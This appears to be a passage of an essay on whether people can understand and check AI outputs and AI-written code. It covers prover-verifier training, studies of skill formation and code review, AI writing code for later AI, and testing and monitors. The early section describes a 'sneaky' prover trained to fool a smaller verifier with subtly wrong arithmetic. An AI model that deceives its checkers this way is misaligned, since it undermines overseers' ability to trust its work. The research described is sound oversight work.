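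OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports an experiment in which 75 people had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution written by a language model was correct. The experiment collected 15,983 judgements across the models compared, and people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. They might have done better with more time, so the experiment shows how hard the solutions were to check quickly.

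Kirchner and colleagues call a solution legible if a reader can tell whether it is right. A solution can be legible in this sense without showing how the network reached its answer.

To make solutions easier to check, the researchers trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to judge whether a solution was correct. The large model, the prover, earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then trained the verifier on these solutions and repeated the process, so the prover had to find new ways to fool it. In one problem, two flatmates need to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint covers 400. The sneaky solution gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so its answer is four gallons instead of three.

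Over the rounds, people also got better at judging the helpful solutions, even though only the small model had checked them during training. By the end, the solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and the prover was much more accurate than the original. But its accuracy had improved only half as much as that of the model trained for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two models' accuracy at 60% and 80%, respectively.

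The verifier also had to be the right size. Training worked when the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. With a ten-thousandth, the solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense, and when the verifier was as large as the prover, people found the solutions hard to follow. The researchers could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. The method also requires problems with known answers, and they tried it on only one fairly easy set.

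They suspected that they had overestimated the loss of accuracy, because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and an explanation for the reader. They suggested using a second model to rewrite the working. Kim and Lee tried this with smaller models. They trained a solver only for correct answers, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form with the same final answers. On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translator 56.9%. Their version of the older method got 22.3%.

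This suggests that most of the loss may be avoidable, but the comparison has weaknesses. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the older method may have done badly partly because the model had no chance to reason before writing its proof. They also didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. A solution that looks clear may still be hard to verify. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that reasoning can make sense from one step to the next while skipping something essential that only a stronger model could fill in.

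Unlike a compiler, Kim and Lee's translator has to preserve only the final answer, so it may produce a sound argument that the solver never used. A reader can use that argument to check the answer, but not to find out how the solver works or whether it will solve a different kind of problem correctly.

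## Software written by AI, including the software that builds AI

Language models also write programs, and the programs are much easier to read than the models. The code is in an ordinary programming language, usually with sensible names and comments, and a competent programmer can say what each line does. But this doesn't guarantee that anybody understands the whole program. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the most important product of programming is the knowledge in the programmers' heads, and that the program's text can't contain all of it.

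### What the text leaves out

Naur called this knowledge a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone with such a theory can do a thing and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world, why it is the way it is, and how best to change the program when the world changes.

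His main example was a compiler written by one group, A, that another group, B, wanted to adapt to a slightly larger language on a different computer. B had the annotated code, long notes on the design, and access to A for advice. A saw that in several major cases, B's proposals for adding the new features ignored facilities the compiler already had, even though the documentation discussed them at length. B's patches would have ruined the compiler's structure, but A could immediately suggest simple solutions that used it. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it ineffective.

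Naur said that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, though it may keep running and giving useful results. The problem shows only when somebody needs a change and nobody can say how to make it properly. He thought a new team could never recover the theory from the documentation alone, and would usually do better to write a new program.

Naur's evidence is thin, consisting of only the compiler and a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories. The system's makers easily solved problems that its customers' programmers could not, even with full documentation. "Never" is also too strong. Naur concedes that a new team may arrive at a different theory, at considerable expense, and that theory could be good enough for maintaining the program. Nanda and colleagues worked out how their network added numbers by studying the network alone, with no author to ask. The argument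 is more convincing as a warning that people acquire this knowledge slowly from a text and much faster by writing the program or talking to someone who did.

### A request is not source code

An AI-written program can be dead in Naur's sense on the day it is finished. A person asks for it, the model writes it, it passes its tests, and nobody has ever held its theory. But an engineer who works out the design and leaves only the routine parts to the model may understand the result almost as well as if they had typed it.

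Programmers were able to stop reading compiled instructions decades ago because the source code fixes what the compiled program must do. A request in English doesn't fix what the source code must do, so reading the request is no substitute for reading the code. Suppose someone asks for a program that splits a restaurant bill equally. For three people and a bill of £100, the program could charge each person £33.33 and leave a penny unpaid, charge each £33.34 and collect two pence too much, or charge one person £33.34 and the others £33.33. The model has to pick one, and someone who reads the request but not the code won't learn that there was a choice.

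For the same reason, engineers can't check a model's code the way the Utah team checked compilers. If a valid test program gave different results under two C compilers, at least one compiler had a bug. But if two models write bill-splitting programs that give different results, both programs may satisfy the request. The same model may also write a different program when someone repeats the request, so a firm that keeps the request but loses the code can't count on getting the same program back. People can use tests or a formal specification to settle what the request leaves open, but they first have to notice those decisions and make them themselves.

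### Learning a library with and without AI

Programmers who let a model write their code may also learn less about the tools it uses. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial that tested this. According to Anthropic's summary, the participants were 52 mostly junior software engineers who used the language Python every week but didn't know Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio. One group had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request, and the other had no AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

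The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. If AI made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in a hundred trials. The AI group also finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, which people need to catch mistakes in AI-written code. The researchers suspect the engineers without AI learned to debug because they made more mistakes with Trio and had to fix them.

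The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
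| Began with questions but ended by handing over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better engineers may have asked more questions. The quiz also came minutes after the task and covered a library, which is much less to understand than the theory of a large program. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software developer Sean Goedecke questions some readers' conclusion that the trial proves AI makes people slower and dumber. The trial doesn't prove that AI makes people slower, since the AI group was slightly faster.

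Other trials have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. But in a set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help improved people's immediate results and lowered their later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. Results were more consistent on who benefited, with the gains going mainly to people who asked for explanations and the losses mainly to those who asked for solutions.

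### Three times as many changes to review

Shen and Tamkin's participants worked for little more than an hour, whereas *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a whole software company for 28 months. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, which a colleague normally reviews before the team merges it. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, with colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months as a control.

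Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In the researchers' main estimate, AI increased output by a factor of 1.46. They are less sure of the size of this effect than of its direction, because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not just cut their work into smaller pieces. By the end of this period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

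The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that reviewers commented on fell from 39% to 21%. They approved about half without comment throughout.

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 in April 2026. People commented on 39 of the 100 and about 65 of the 310, so they commented on more pull requests than before, though a smaller share. The number that no person reviewed at all rose from 11 to about 99.

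The extra unreviewed code did no obvious harm. Developers did not undo merged changes more often, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that their measures miss outages and code that becomes harder to maintain.

The measures are also weak evidence about understanding. Programmers review one another's code both to find mistakes and to learn how the program is changing, and a count of undone changes reflects only the first purpose. On Naur's account, a program without a theory would run without trouble until somebody had to change it. The company's developers were constantly changing their programs, so bad patches should eventually have slowed them down, but ten months may be too short to tell, since Naur's compiler decayed over about ten years. AI raised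 output by about 44% in the company's repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an effect the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. Old code may depend more on knowledge that nobody wrote down, but the newer repositories also used more modern technology, which could also explain the difference.

Direct evidence on maintenance is scarce and mixed. He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment by Markus Borg and others that found no penalty when new developers took over code that others had written with AI. They also cite a study by Martin-Lopez and others that found weaker understanding and a weaker sense of ownership among developers who used AI.

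In open-source projects, where volunteers often contribute to code they don't own, people seem to review AI-written code even less. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person with AI closed without any explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code got through faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. When people do review AI-written code, it takes them longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. The paper itself found no extra rounds at the company it studied, but AI-written changes there took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

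### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program for running JavaScript, the main language of web pages, outside a browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes his estimate that a small team would have needed a year. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

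He wanted Rust because Bun kept crashing. Bun frees some of its memory automatically, but programmers had to release the rest by hand, and mistakes are easy to make where the two meet. Rust's compiler rejects many programs with such mistakes.

One person reading 400 lines an hour for eight hours a day would need about 167 days to read a program of that length, so Sumner had to rely on other checks. He spent three hours discussing the job with Claude before it wrote any code. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes trial runs and adversarial review, in which AI agents look for faults in other agents' work. Bun also had a large test suite from when it was written in Zig, and Sumner had wanted to see how hard it would be to make a Rust version pass it.

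Other programmers noticed the experiment on 5 May and objected. Sumner replied that they were overreacting and that there was a very high chance he would throw all the code away. *Opinion on Bun's RIIR*, a critical blog post, points out that the project merged the code nine days later. Some critics also complained that about half the Rust files contained the keyword "unsafe", which allows operations that Rust's compiler cannot check. If so, the port gained less protection than the switch to Rust suggests, although the team may have meant to remove these passages gradually.

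Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on the Rust version since a 17 June release. By his account, it started 10% faster on Linux and otherwise "barely anyone noticed." Willison found a Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code that was higher than that of any public release. This supports the claim that people were already using the port, but doesn't show how many bugs it has.

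A port is an unusually favourable job for AI. The new program should do whatever the old one did, which settles most of the questions that a request in English leaves open. Sumner's team also knew Bun already, and their knowledge of its design still applies wherever the port kept that design. If Claude had written half a million lines of new software from a description, they would have had neither advantage. Bun itself began as a port in 2021, when Sumner translated part of another program by hand, line by line, from the language Go into Zig. Doing so presumably taught him how that program worked, but nobody learned that way from the second port.

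### A search that writes readable code

Like Hillis's simulated evolution, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, searches for better programs. An engineer supplies a starting program and another program that scores candidates. Language models propose edits, the computer runs and scores each edited version, and the better versions go into a collection that later proposals draw on. Hillis's system changed its programs at random, whereas AlphaEvolve's edits come from models trained on code that people wrote, so its candidates tend to look like human code even when the score doesn't reward that.

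One of its results helps to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Let *c* be the fraction of a machine's free processing power that a job would use, and *m* the fraction of its free memory. The formula gives each machine this score, and a higher score is better:

score = −(*c* + *m* + *c*/*m* + *m*/*c*)

If a job would take half of a machine's processing power and half of its memory, the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. If it would take 20% of the processing power and 80% of the memory, the score is −(0.2 + 0.8 + 0.25 + 4) = −5.25. The formula therefore favours machines where the job would use similar shares of both, which makes it less likely that a machine runs out of memory while its processors are idle. Google reported that the formula recovered 0.7% of its worldwide computing capacity on average. Google preferred the formula to a neural network partly because engineers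 could interpret and debug it.

The search produced the formula without an explanation, but the formula is short enough for a person to work out why it works, as with the superoptimizer's three instructions. Other results are easier to check than to explain. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs when applied twice. A person can confirm that it works by expanding the algebra, but this doesn't show why 48 multiplications are enough.

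Google also used AlphaEvolve to speed up a calculation in the training of Gemini, the family of models that proposes AlphaEvolve's edits. Google reports that this shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

### AI's share in building AI

AI now does much of the work of building later AI. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. It also says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

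Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. AI at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work. Claude leads a task if it does most of it from start to finish after a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the results. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can fill this role without understanding what they approve.

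All these numbers come from Anthropic, which sells Claude and used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. They measure how much work AI does, which may have little to do with how fast research advances. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report says AI has made research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast.

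Eight times the code and less than twice the speed can both be true. If a fraction *p* of the work goes *s* times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole job speeds up by this factor, a rule that engineers call Amdahl's law:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose people spend 20% of their time reviewing code, and AI makes the other 80% of the work eight times as fast. The whole job then goes 1/(0.2 + 0.1), or about 3.3, times as fast, and review takes up two thirds of the new total time. Even if the other work took no time, the job would go only five times as fast. The Decoder applies this limit, known as Amdahl's law, to Anthropic, where human code review has become the bottleneck. A company in that position gains more speed from cutting back on review than from writing code faster.

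Bodkin and colleagues quote Dario Amodei as saying that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI is speeding up progress, and that this process, recursive self-improvement, is starting to happen at Anthropic and elsewhere. The figures on code make the evidence for sustained acceleration look stronger than it is. For progress to keep accelerating, each generation of models would have to speed up research enough to bring the next one sooner, and a single improvement of less than twofold doesn't show that. More output may also cost much more. At the company that He and colleagues studied, output per developer rose about 1.7 times between July 2025 and April 2026, while spending on Claude Code per pull request rose more than tenfold.

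### What people still read

People still choose most of the research questions. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Anthropic sees this judgement, which it calls research taste, as the main thing Claude lacks. Once a question is chosen, a model may write the code, another copy may review it, and a model may run the experiment and summarise the results. Anthropic uses an automated Claude reviewer to check every proposed change to its code. The experiments help produce a new model, whose weights researchers can only partly interpret, and that model then writes code for the next one.

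Some people at AI companies say they no longer read much of this code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who barely looks at raw code any more and thinks researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of research done by models. Another OpenAI researcher, who writes as "roon", said that people had to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first had produced. He thought people had still been reading the code about one model generation earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing.

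Bodkin and colleagues collected these few personal remarks to argue for more oversight, so the remarks don't show how common the experience is. The researchers also examined leading open-source AI projects and found more code and fewer human review comments per line. Code from fleets of automated accounts received far fewer still.

The code and the experiments are the parts of this chain that people could still follow. A competent engineer with enough time can read the training code, so in Wood and Rebera's terms it is opaque in practice rather than in principle. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI's work to overwhelm people long before the work becomes too difficult for experts. If a flaw in the code affects a trained model, the developer may never find it, or may have to train the model again, which is expensive.

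One proposal is for independent auditors to pick pieces of research and question the people responsible for them, as examiners do at a thesis defence. The researchers would have to explain the design, the code and the decisions behind it without help from AI. At least one person would have to be able to explain each important part. If nobody could, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work. Auditors would not expect anyone to explain the inside of a trained model beyond what the field already knows. The exam comes close to testing whether the researchers have a theory, in Naur's sense, of what they built.

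The auditors would need only a sample. If nobody properly understands a fraction *f* of a company's projects, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If nobody understands 25% of the projects, 17 random audits have about a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If the fraction is only 5%, the auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance. Audits could therefore reveal a widespread loss of understanding with fairly few checks, but they could easily miss a single project that nobody understands. As far as Bodkin and colleagues know, no AI company has to pass such a test before it continues development.

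### Asking the model to explain

Models can also document, explain and simplify the code they write in seconds, and many developers already use them this way. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed had used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review.

Naur's compiler story supports this reply. Group B couldn't rely on the documentation, but asking group A questions worked, and a model that answers questions about a program is more like group A than like a manual. Naur insisted that only people can hold a program's theory, because nobody can write down rules for judging whether a new demand resembles something the program already does. But nobody wrote down such rules for language models either. If a model can explain a program, justify its parts and change it well, it meets the criteria Naur set for programmers.

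Unlike group A, a model usually has no memory of why it made its choices. Unless someone kept a record, a model that opens the code a month later has to work out the reasons from the text, as group B did. It may then give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the original choice, like the translator that Kim and Lee trained to justify another model's answers. For maintenance, a good reason may be enough, even if it wasn't the original one. A programmer can test it by using it to predict what a change will do, then making the change.

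Letting the same model write, review and explain the code is riskier, because one misunderstanding could affect all three tasks. A second model from another company might catch the mistake, as Wheeler's second compiler did, but language models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may make the same mistake.

Models can also rewrite a program to make it shorter and clearer, and engineers can run the old tests on the new version. This would help if people asked for it often enough. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the code grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million between 2024 and 2026, so any simplifying removed less code than was added.

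Explanations help only people who ask for them and take the time to read them. *Level Up!* found no sign that teams using AI to review code had solved the problem of having too much to review. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, everyone in the AI group had an assistant that could explain the code. Of the 24 people whose habits the researchers classified, only 12 used the assistant mainly to understand what they were doing, although all of them knew a quiz was coming.

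## Whether reliable performance is enough

Many of the engineers in Shen and Tamkin's trial wanted working code and didn't much mind how it worked. Some philosophers defend this attitude, arguing that people are justified in relying on a tool if it gives the right result often enough. Others reply that people must understand a tool to predict what it will do in new conditions, repair it, and know when to trust it. A third view is that understanding is worth having even if it never improves a result.

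### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended medical software that makes accurate diagnoses nobody can explain. He pointed out that doctors already use treatments they can't fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. London traces the point to Aristotle, who observed that people with experience but no theory often get better results than people who know only the theory.

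Wrong explanations can also do harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually proved them wrong. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although researchers usually have a theory of why each should work.

London concludes that careful trials are better evidence than a plausible mechanism, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". If an opaque program missed 5% of tumours and a readable one missed 8%, a hospital that chose the readable one would miss tumours in 300 more of every 10,000 patients who had them.

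The best-known counterexample is Rich Caruana and his colleagues' neural network for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than average, which they were, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the network to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the treatment that kept them alive. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model because they could see how asthma affected its predictions and correct them.

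London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care. He would therefore approve each system only for the tasks on which researchers have tested it, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. He would also have researchers compare it with existing practice in trials that measure patients' health, and keep checking it afterwards.

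This is a good rule, but someone has to notice that predicting deaths and deciding who needs care are different tasks. More testing on the hospital's old records wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the network's predictions matched them. A doctor could have found it without looking inside the network, by changing "asthma" from yes to no in a patient's record and watching the predicted risk go up. She would have needed to understand the hospital rather than the network to see why that was dangerous. A readable model would still have made her job easier, since it shows the effect of every entry, including those nobody thinks to change.

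Other critics argue that a diagnosis helps a patient only if the doctor acts on it properly. Suppose doctors working alone are right in 80% of cases. An opaque program is right in 92%, but doctors are unsure how to interpret it and follow it only 60% of the time, more or less at random. They are then right in 0.6 × 92 + 0.4 × 80 = 87.2% of cases. If a readable program is right in 90% of cases and doctors follow it 90% of the time, they are right in 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 80 = 89%. These figures are invented, but the trials London recommends would show which program helps patients more, because patients' health depends partly on how doctors respond to the software. If the readable program did better in such a trial, its performance would still be the reason to choose it.

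### Reasons to believe a result

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, defend a similar view of computer simulations. Nobody can follow every step of a large simulation, but they argue that scientists can still have good grounds for believing its results. They rely on a form of process reliabilism, the theory that people have good grounds for a belief if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if they can't explain the process. Most people trust their eyesight in this way without knowing any optics. Durán and Formanek discuss four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: checks on the program and its results, tests of whether the results survive small changes in the assumptions, the track record of similar simulations, and the judgement of experts.

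*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to algorithms in general. Durán thinks an output can be justified from outside the algorithm, whereas people who demand transparency want to justify it by showing how the algorithm's functions and variables produced it. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) applies this idea to medical AI, but treats responsibility and patients' autonomy as separate ethical questions. A doctor may have good reason to believe a program's diagnosis even if nobody has settled who is responsible for its mistakes.

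The theory explains how people can reasonably believe results they can't trace, but a process is reliable only for some range of inputs. Gatmiry and colleagues' one-layer networks sorted random lists perfectly but failed on consecutive numbers, so whether they are reliable depends on which lists they receive. Somebody has to decide which tests resemble real use. People know from experience that they see badly in fog, but they may not know which conditions make a new network fail.

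Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes how a network may learn to identify cancer from non-medical information accidentally left in the images. If the test images come from the same source, they may contain the same information, and the network will pass the test. Ratti says such errors are hard to anticipate because people often can't express what the network relies on in meaningful human concepts.

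The case for reliabilism is also stronger for simulations than for neural networks. An expert can judge a climate simulation partly because people wrote its equations from known physics. Nobody writes down what a neural network should compute at each step. Experts can examine its training data and test results, but they have no comparable theory for checking its inner workings.

### Intellectual debt

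Flint accepts testing alone for simple artifacts, but thinks people need to know how a sophisticated one works before they can decide whether to trust it. His example is a new aircraft, which American regulators approve on the basis of both tests and the manufacturer's description of how each subsystem works.

In *Intellectual Debt*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2022) says that we accrue intellectual debt when we use answers that work without knowing why they work. This debt can be worth taking on. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, but by his account, nobody explained how it worked until 1995. He says that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because its workings were unknown.

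The history of aspirin also shows what people gain by learning how something works after they have started using it. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain and inflammation but also protect the stomach lining. This explained both the pain relief and the stomach trouble. Chemists later designed drugs to block the enzyme mainly responsible for the pain while sparing the one that protects the stomach. Merck withdrew one of these drugs, Vioxx, in 2004 after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Chemists had known which enzyme to target because they understood part of the mechanism, but they still needed a trial to discover this risk.

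Zittrain worries that people can't tell where a system will fail if nobody knows how it works. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that it looked the same to people, but Google's image classifier labeled it guacamole with very high confidence. Such a picture would rarely turn up in an ordinary test, but an attacker could make one.

He is also concerned about systems that affect one another. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found that the cheapest copy of a book about fly genetics on Amazon cost more than $1.7 million. One seller always charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other charged 1.27059 times the first seller's price. Each round of changes therefore multiplied both prices by:

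0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268

A book that started at $50 would pass $1.7 million after 44 rounds.

Zittrain acknowledges that neither rule was opaque. People can understand every part of a system and still fail to foresee what the parts will do together, so explaining a system piece by piece may not be enough. But Eisen could work out both rules from a few days' prices because they were so simple. He would probably have failed if two neural networks had set the prices.

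Combinations also make testing harder. There are 45 possible pairs among 10 drugs and 499,500 among 1,000, and the number of larger combinations grows much faster. Researchers can't run a trial for every pair, and a trial of one pair may reveal nothing about the next. However, if they know which liver enzyme breaks down each drug, they can predict many of the dangerous pairs. This is perhaps the best practical argument for reducing intellectual debt, because an explanation of one drug helps with every combination that includes it.

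Zittrain wants a kind of balance sheet that records where people rely on unexplained systems, but he doesn't propose to ban them. He also suggests giving academics access to the data and algorithms behind widely used ones. Researchers could then start with the cases that look most dangerous. He accepts that a system that invents pizza toppings can remain unexplained, but he is more concerned about one that gives medical advice.

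### How long testing would take

There is a mathematical reason why testing alone can't establish very high reliability. Suppose a system has a probability *p* of failing in each trial. The chance that it passes *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it passes them all, we can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The largest value we can't reject satisfies:

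(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 1%. After 3,000, it could still be 1 in 1,000, as with the 3,000 harmless crop varieties.

The rule also applies to hours of operation. To show that an aircraft's control system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it without a failure for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still need 34 years.

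Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, did a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), using a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed.

Repairing the program during testing doesn't save enough time. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's chance of failing on an input was 98% after the first repair and less than 0.08% after the sixth. In the trend they fitted, each repair divided the failure rate by about four, so programmers would have to fix 23 faults to reach the target. But the remaining faults would cause failures less and less often, so at ten inputs a second, testers would need more than 300,000 years to find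 the 23rd fault alone.

The 3/*n* rule is valid only if the trials resemble real use and are independent, the failure rate stays constant, and testers recognise every failure. Otherwise, the system may be far less reliable than the calculation suggests. No number of good harvests in Iowa could have shown how Texas maize would fare once the fungus arrived.

Few systems need to be as reliable as an aircraft's controls, though. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability people can justify scientifically are "relatively modest", but a modest level is often enough. If a program gets 5% of 10,000 randomly chosen scans wrong, its true error rate is probably within about 0.4 percentage points of that, which is precise enough to compare the program with a radiologist. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying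 Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all.

Testing is also much faster for a program that people use only occasionally. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from a million years to 1.3. London's argument therefore works for diagnostic software, as long as the trials resemble clinical use, but not for flight controls.

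### Backups, monitors and proofs

Engineers may be able to build a safe system around a part they can't test thoroughly. One objection to Flint's sorting example is that nobody should design a system in which a single wrong output kills people.

One option is to have three teams write the same program separately and let the majority decide. Suppose each version fails on one run in a million. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two versions fail on the same run is about:

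3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

At one run a second, the system would fail about once in 93 million hours.

But separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together much more often than independent programs would have. Engineers also cannot confirm independence by testing when joint failures are so rare. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal a joint failure.

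A monitor is more promising when checking an answer is easier than finding one. For Flint's sorting network, a few lines of code can check that the output is in ascending order and contains exactly the numbers in the input. If either check fails, the system can instead use the short sorting program that people have proved correct. Nobody then needs to understand the network, because its mistakes only delay the result.

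A monitor can help even if engineers aren't certain that it is correct. Suppose the main program fails once in 10,000 uses, and engineers estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that the monitor has any fault. The chance of an undetected failure is then at most 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷. Whether the monitor has a fault doesn't depend on what the main program does on a particular run, so engineers don't have to show that the two programs fail independently, but they do have to make sure that a single mistake, such as an error in a shared specification, hasn't distorted both estimates.

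No monitor exists that can reliably check the answers of a network that recognises cats, because a program that could do so could replace the network. Engineers can still set limits, such as a maximum dose for software that orders drugs, but the software could order a wrong dose below the maximum.

Formal verification can cover every possible input, which testing usually can't. But somebody still has to write the specification and decide whether it describes what people want. The early errors in CompCert, a formally verified C compiler, were in parts the proof didn't cover or in its description of the processor. Nobody knows how to write a complete specification for recognising cats or giving good advice.

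Each of these methods reduces how much of the system people need to understand, as long as they understand the monitor, the specification or the reasons for expecting independent failures. Similarly, Thompson and Layzell argued that their circuit would keep working because of its regular reset, although they didn't know how it measured time.

People can't learn from any of the methods how to repair the part that failed. In the summer of 2012, a routine software update at the Royal Bank of Scotland left millions of customers unable to withdraw money or make payments. According to Zittrain, the bank spent days working out what had gone wrong and reconstructing its data. When the requirements for NASA's antenna changed, engineers could run another search, but a bank can't wait for a search to find a new payment system while its customers are unable to get their money.

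An engineer who understands a system can still misjudge how reliable it is. An argument that the system will fail less than once in a billion hours may contain a mistake. If one in a thousand such arguments is wrong, the argument alone can't justify more than 99.9% confidence in its conclusion. Regulators therefore have good reason to want tests as well as explanations.

### Understanding for its own sake

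Some philosophers think understanding is valuable in itself, as well as for what people can do with it. Jonathan Kvanvig argued in 2003 that it has a value beyond that of knowledge. Duncan Pritchard describes it as an achievement, because people can get knowledge by believing an expert but have to grasp an explanation themselves. In one of his examples, a father tells his young son that faulty wiring burned down their house. The boy now knows why the house burned down, but he doesn't understand why if he has no idea how wiring could start a fire.

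Catherine Elgin completely separates understanding from having true beliefs. Scientists understand gases partly through a model that falsely treats molecules as taking up no space. She calls such a simplification a "felicitous falsehood" because it leaves out details that would hide what matters. *Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026) explains that, on her account, someone who grasps a subject can use what they know to reason, explain and act, not just recite it. A complete list of a network's weights contains no falsehoods, but it doesn't give a reader this ability.

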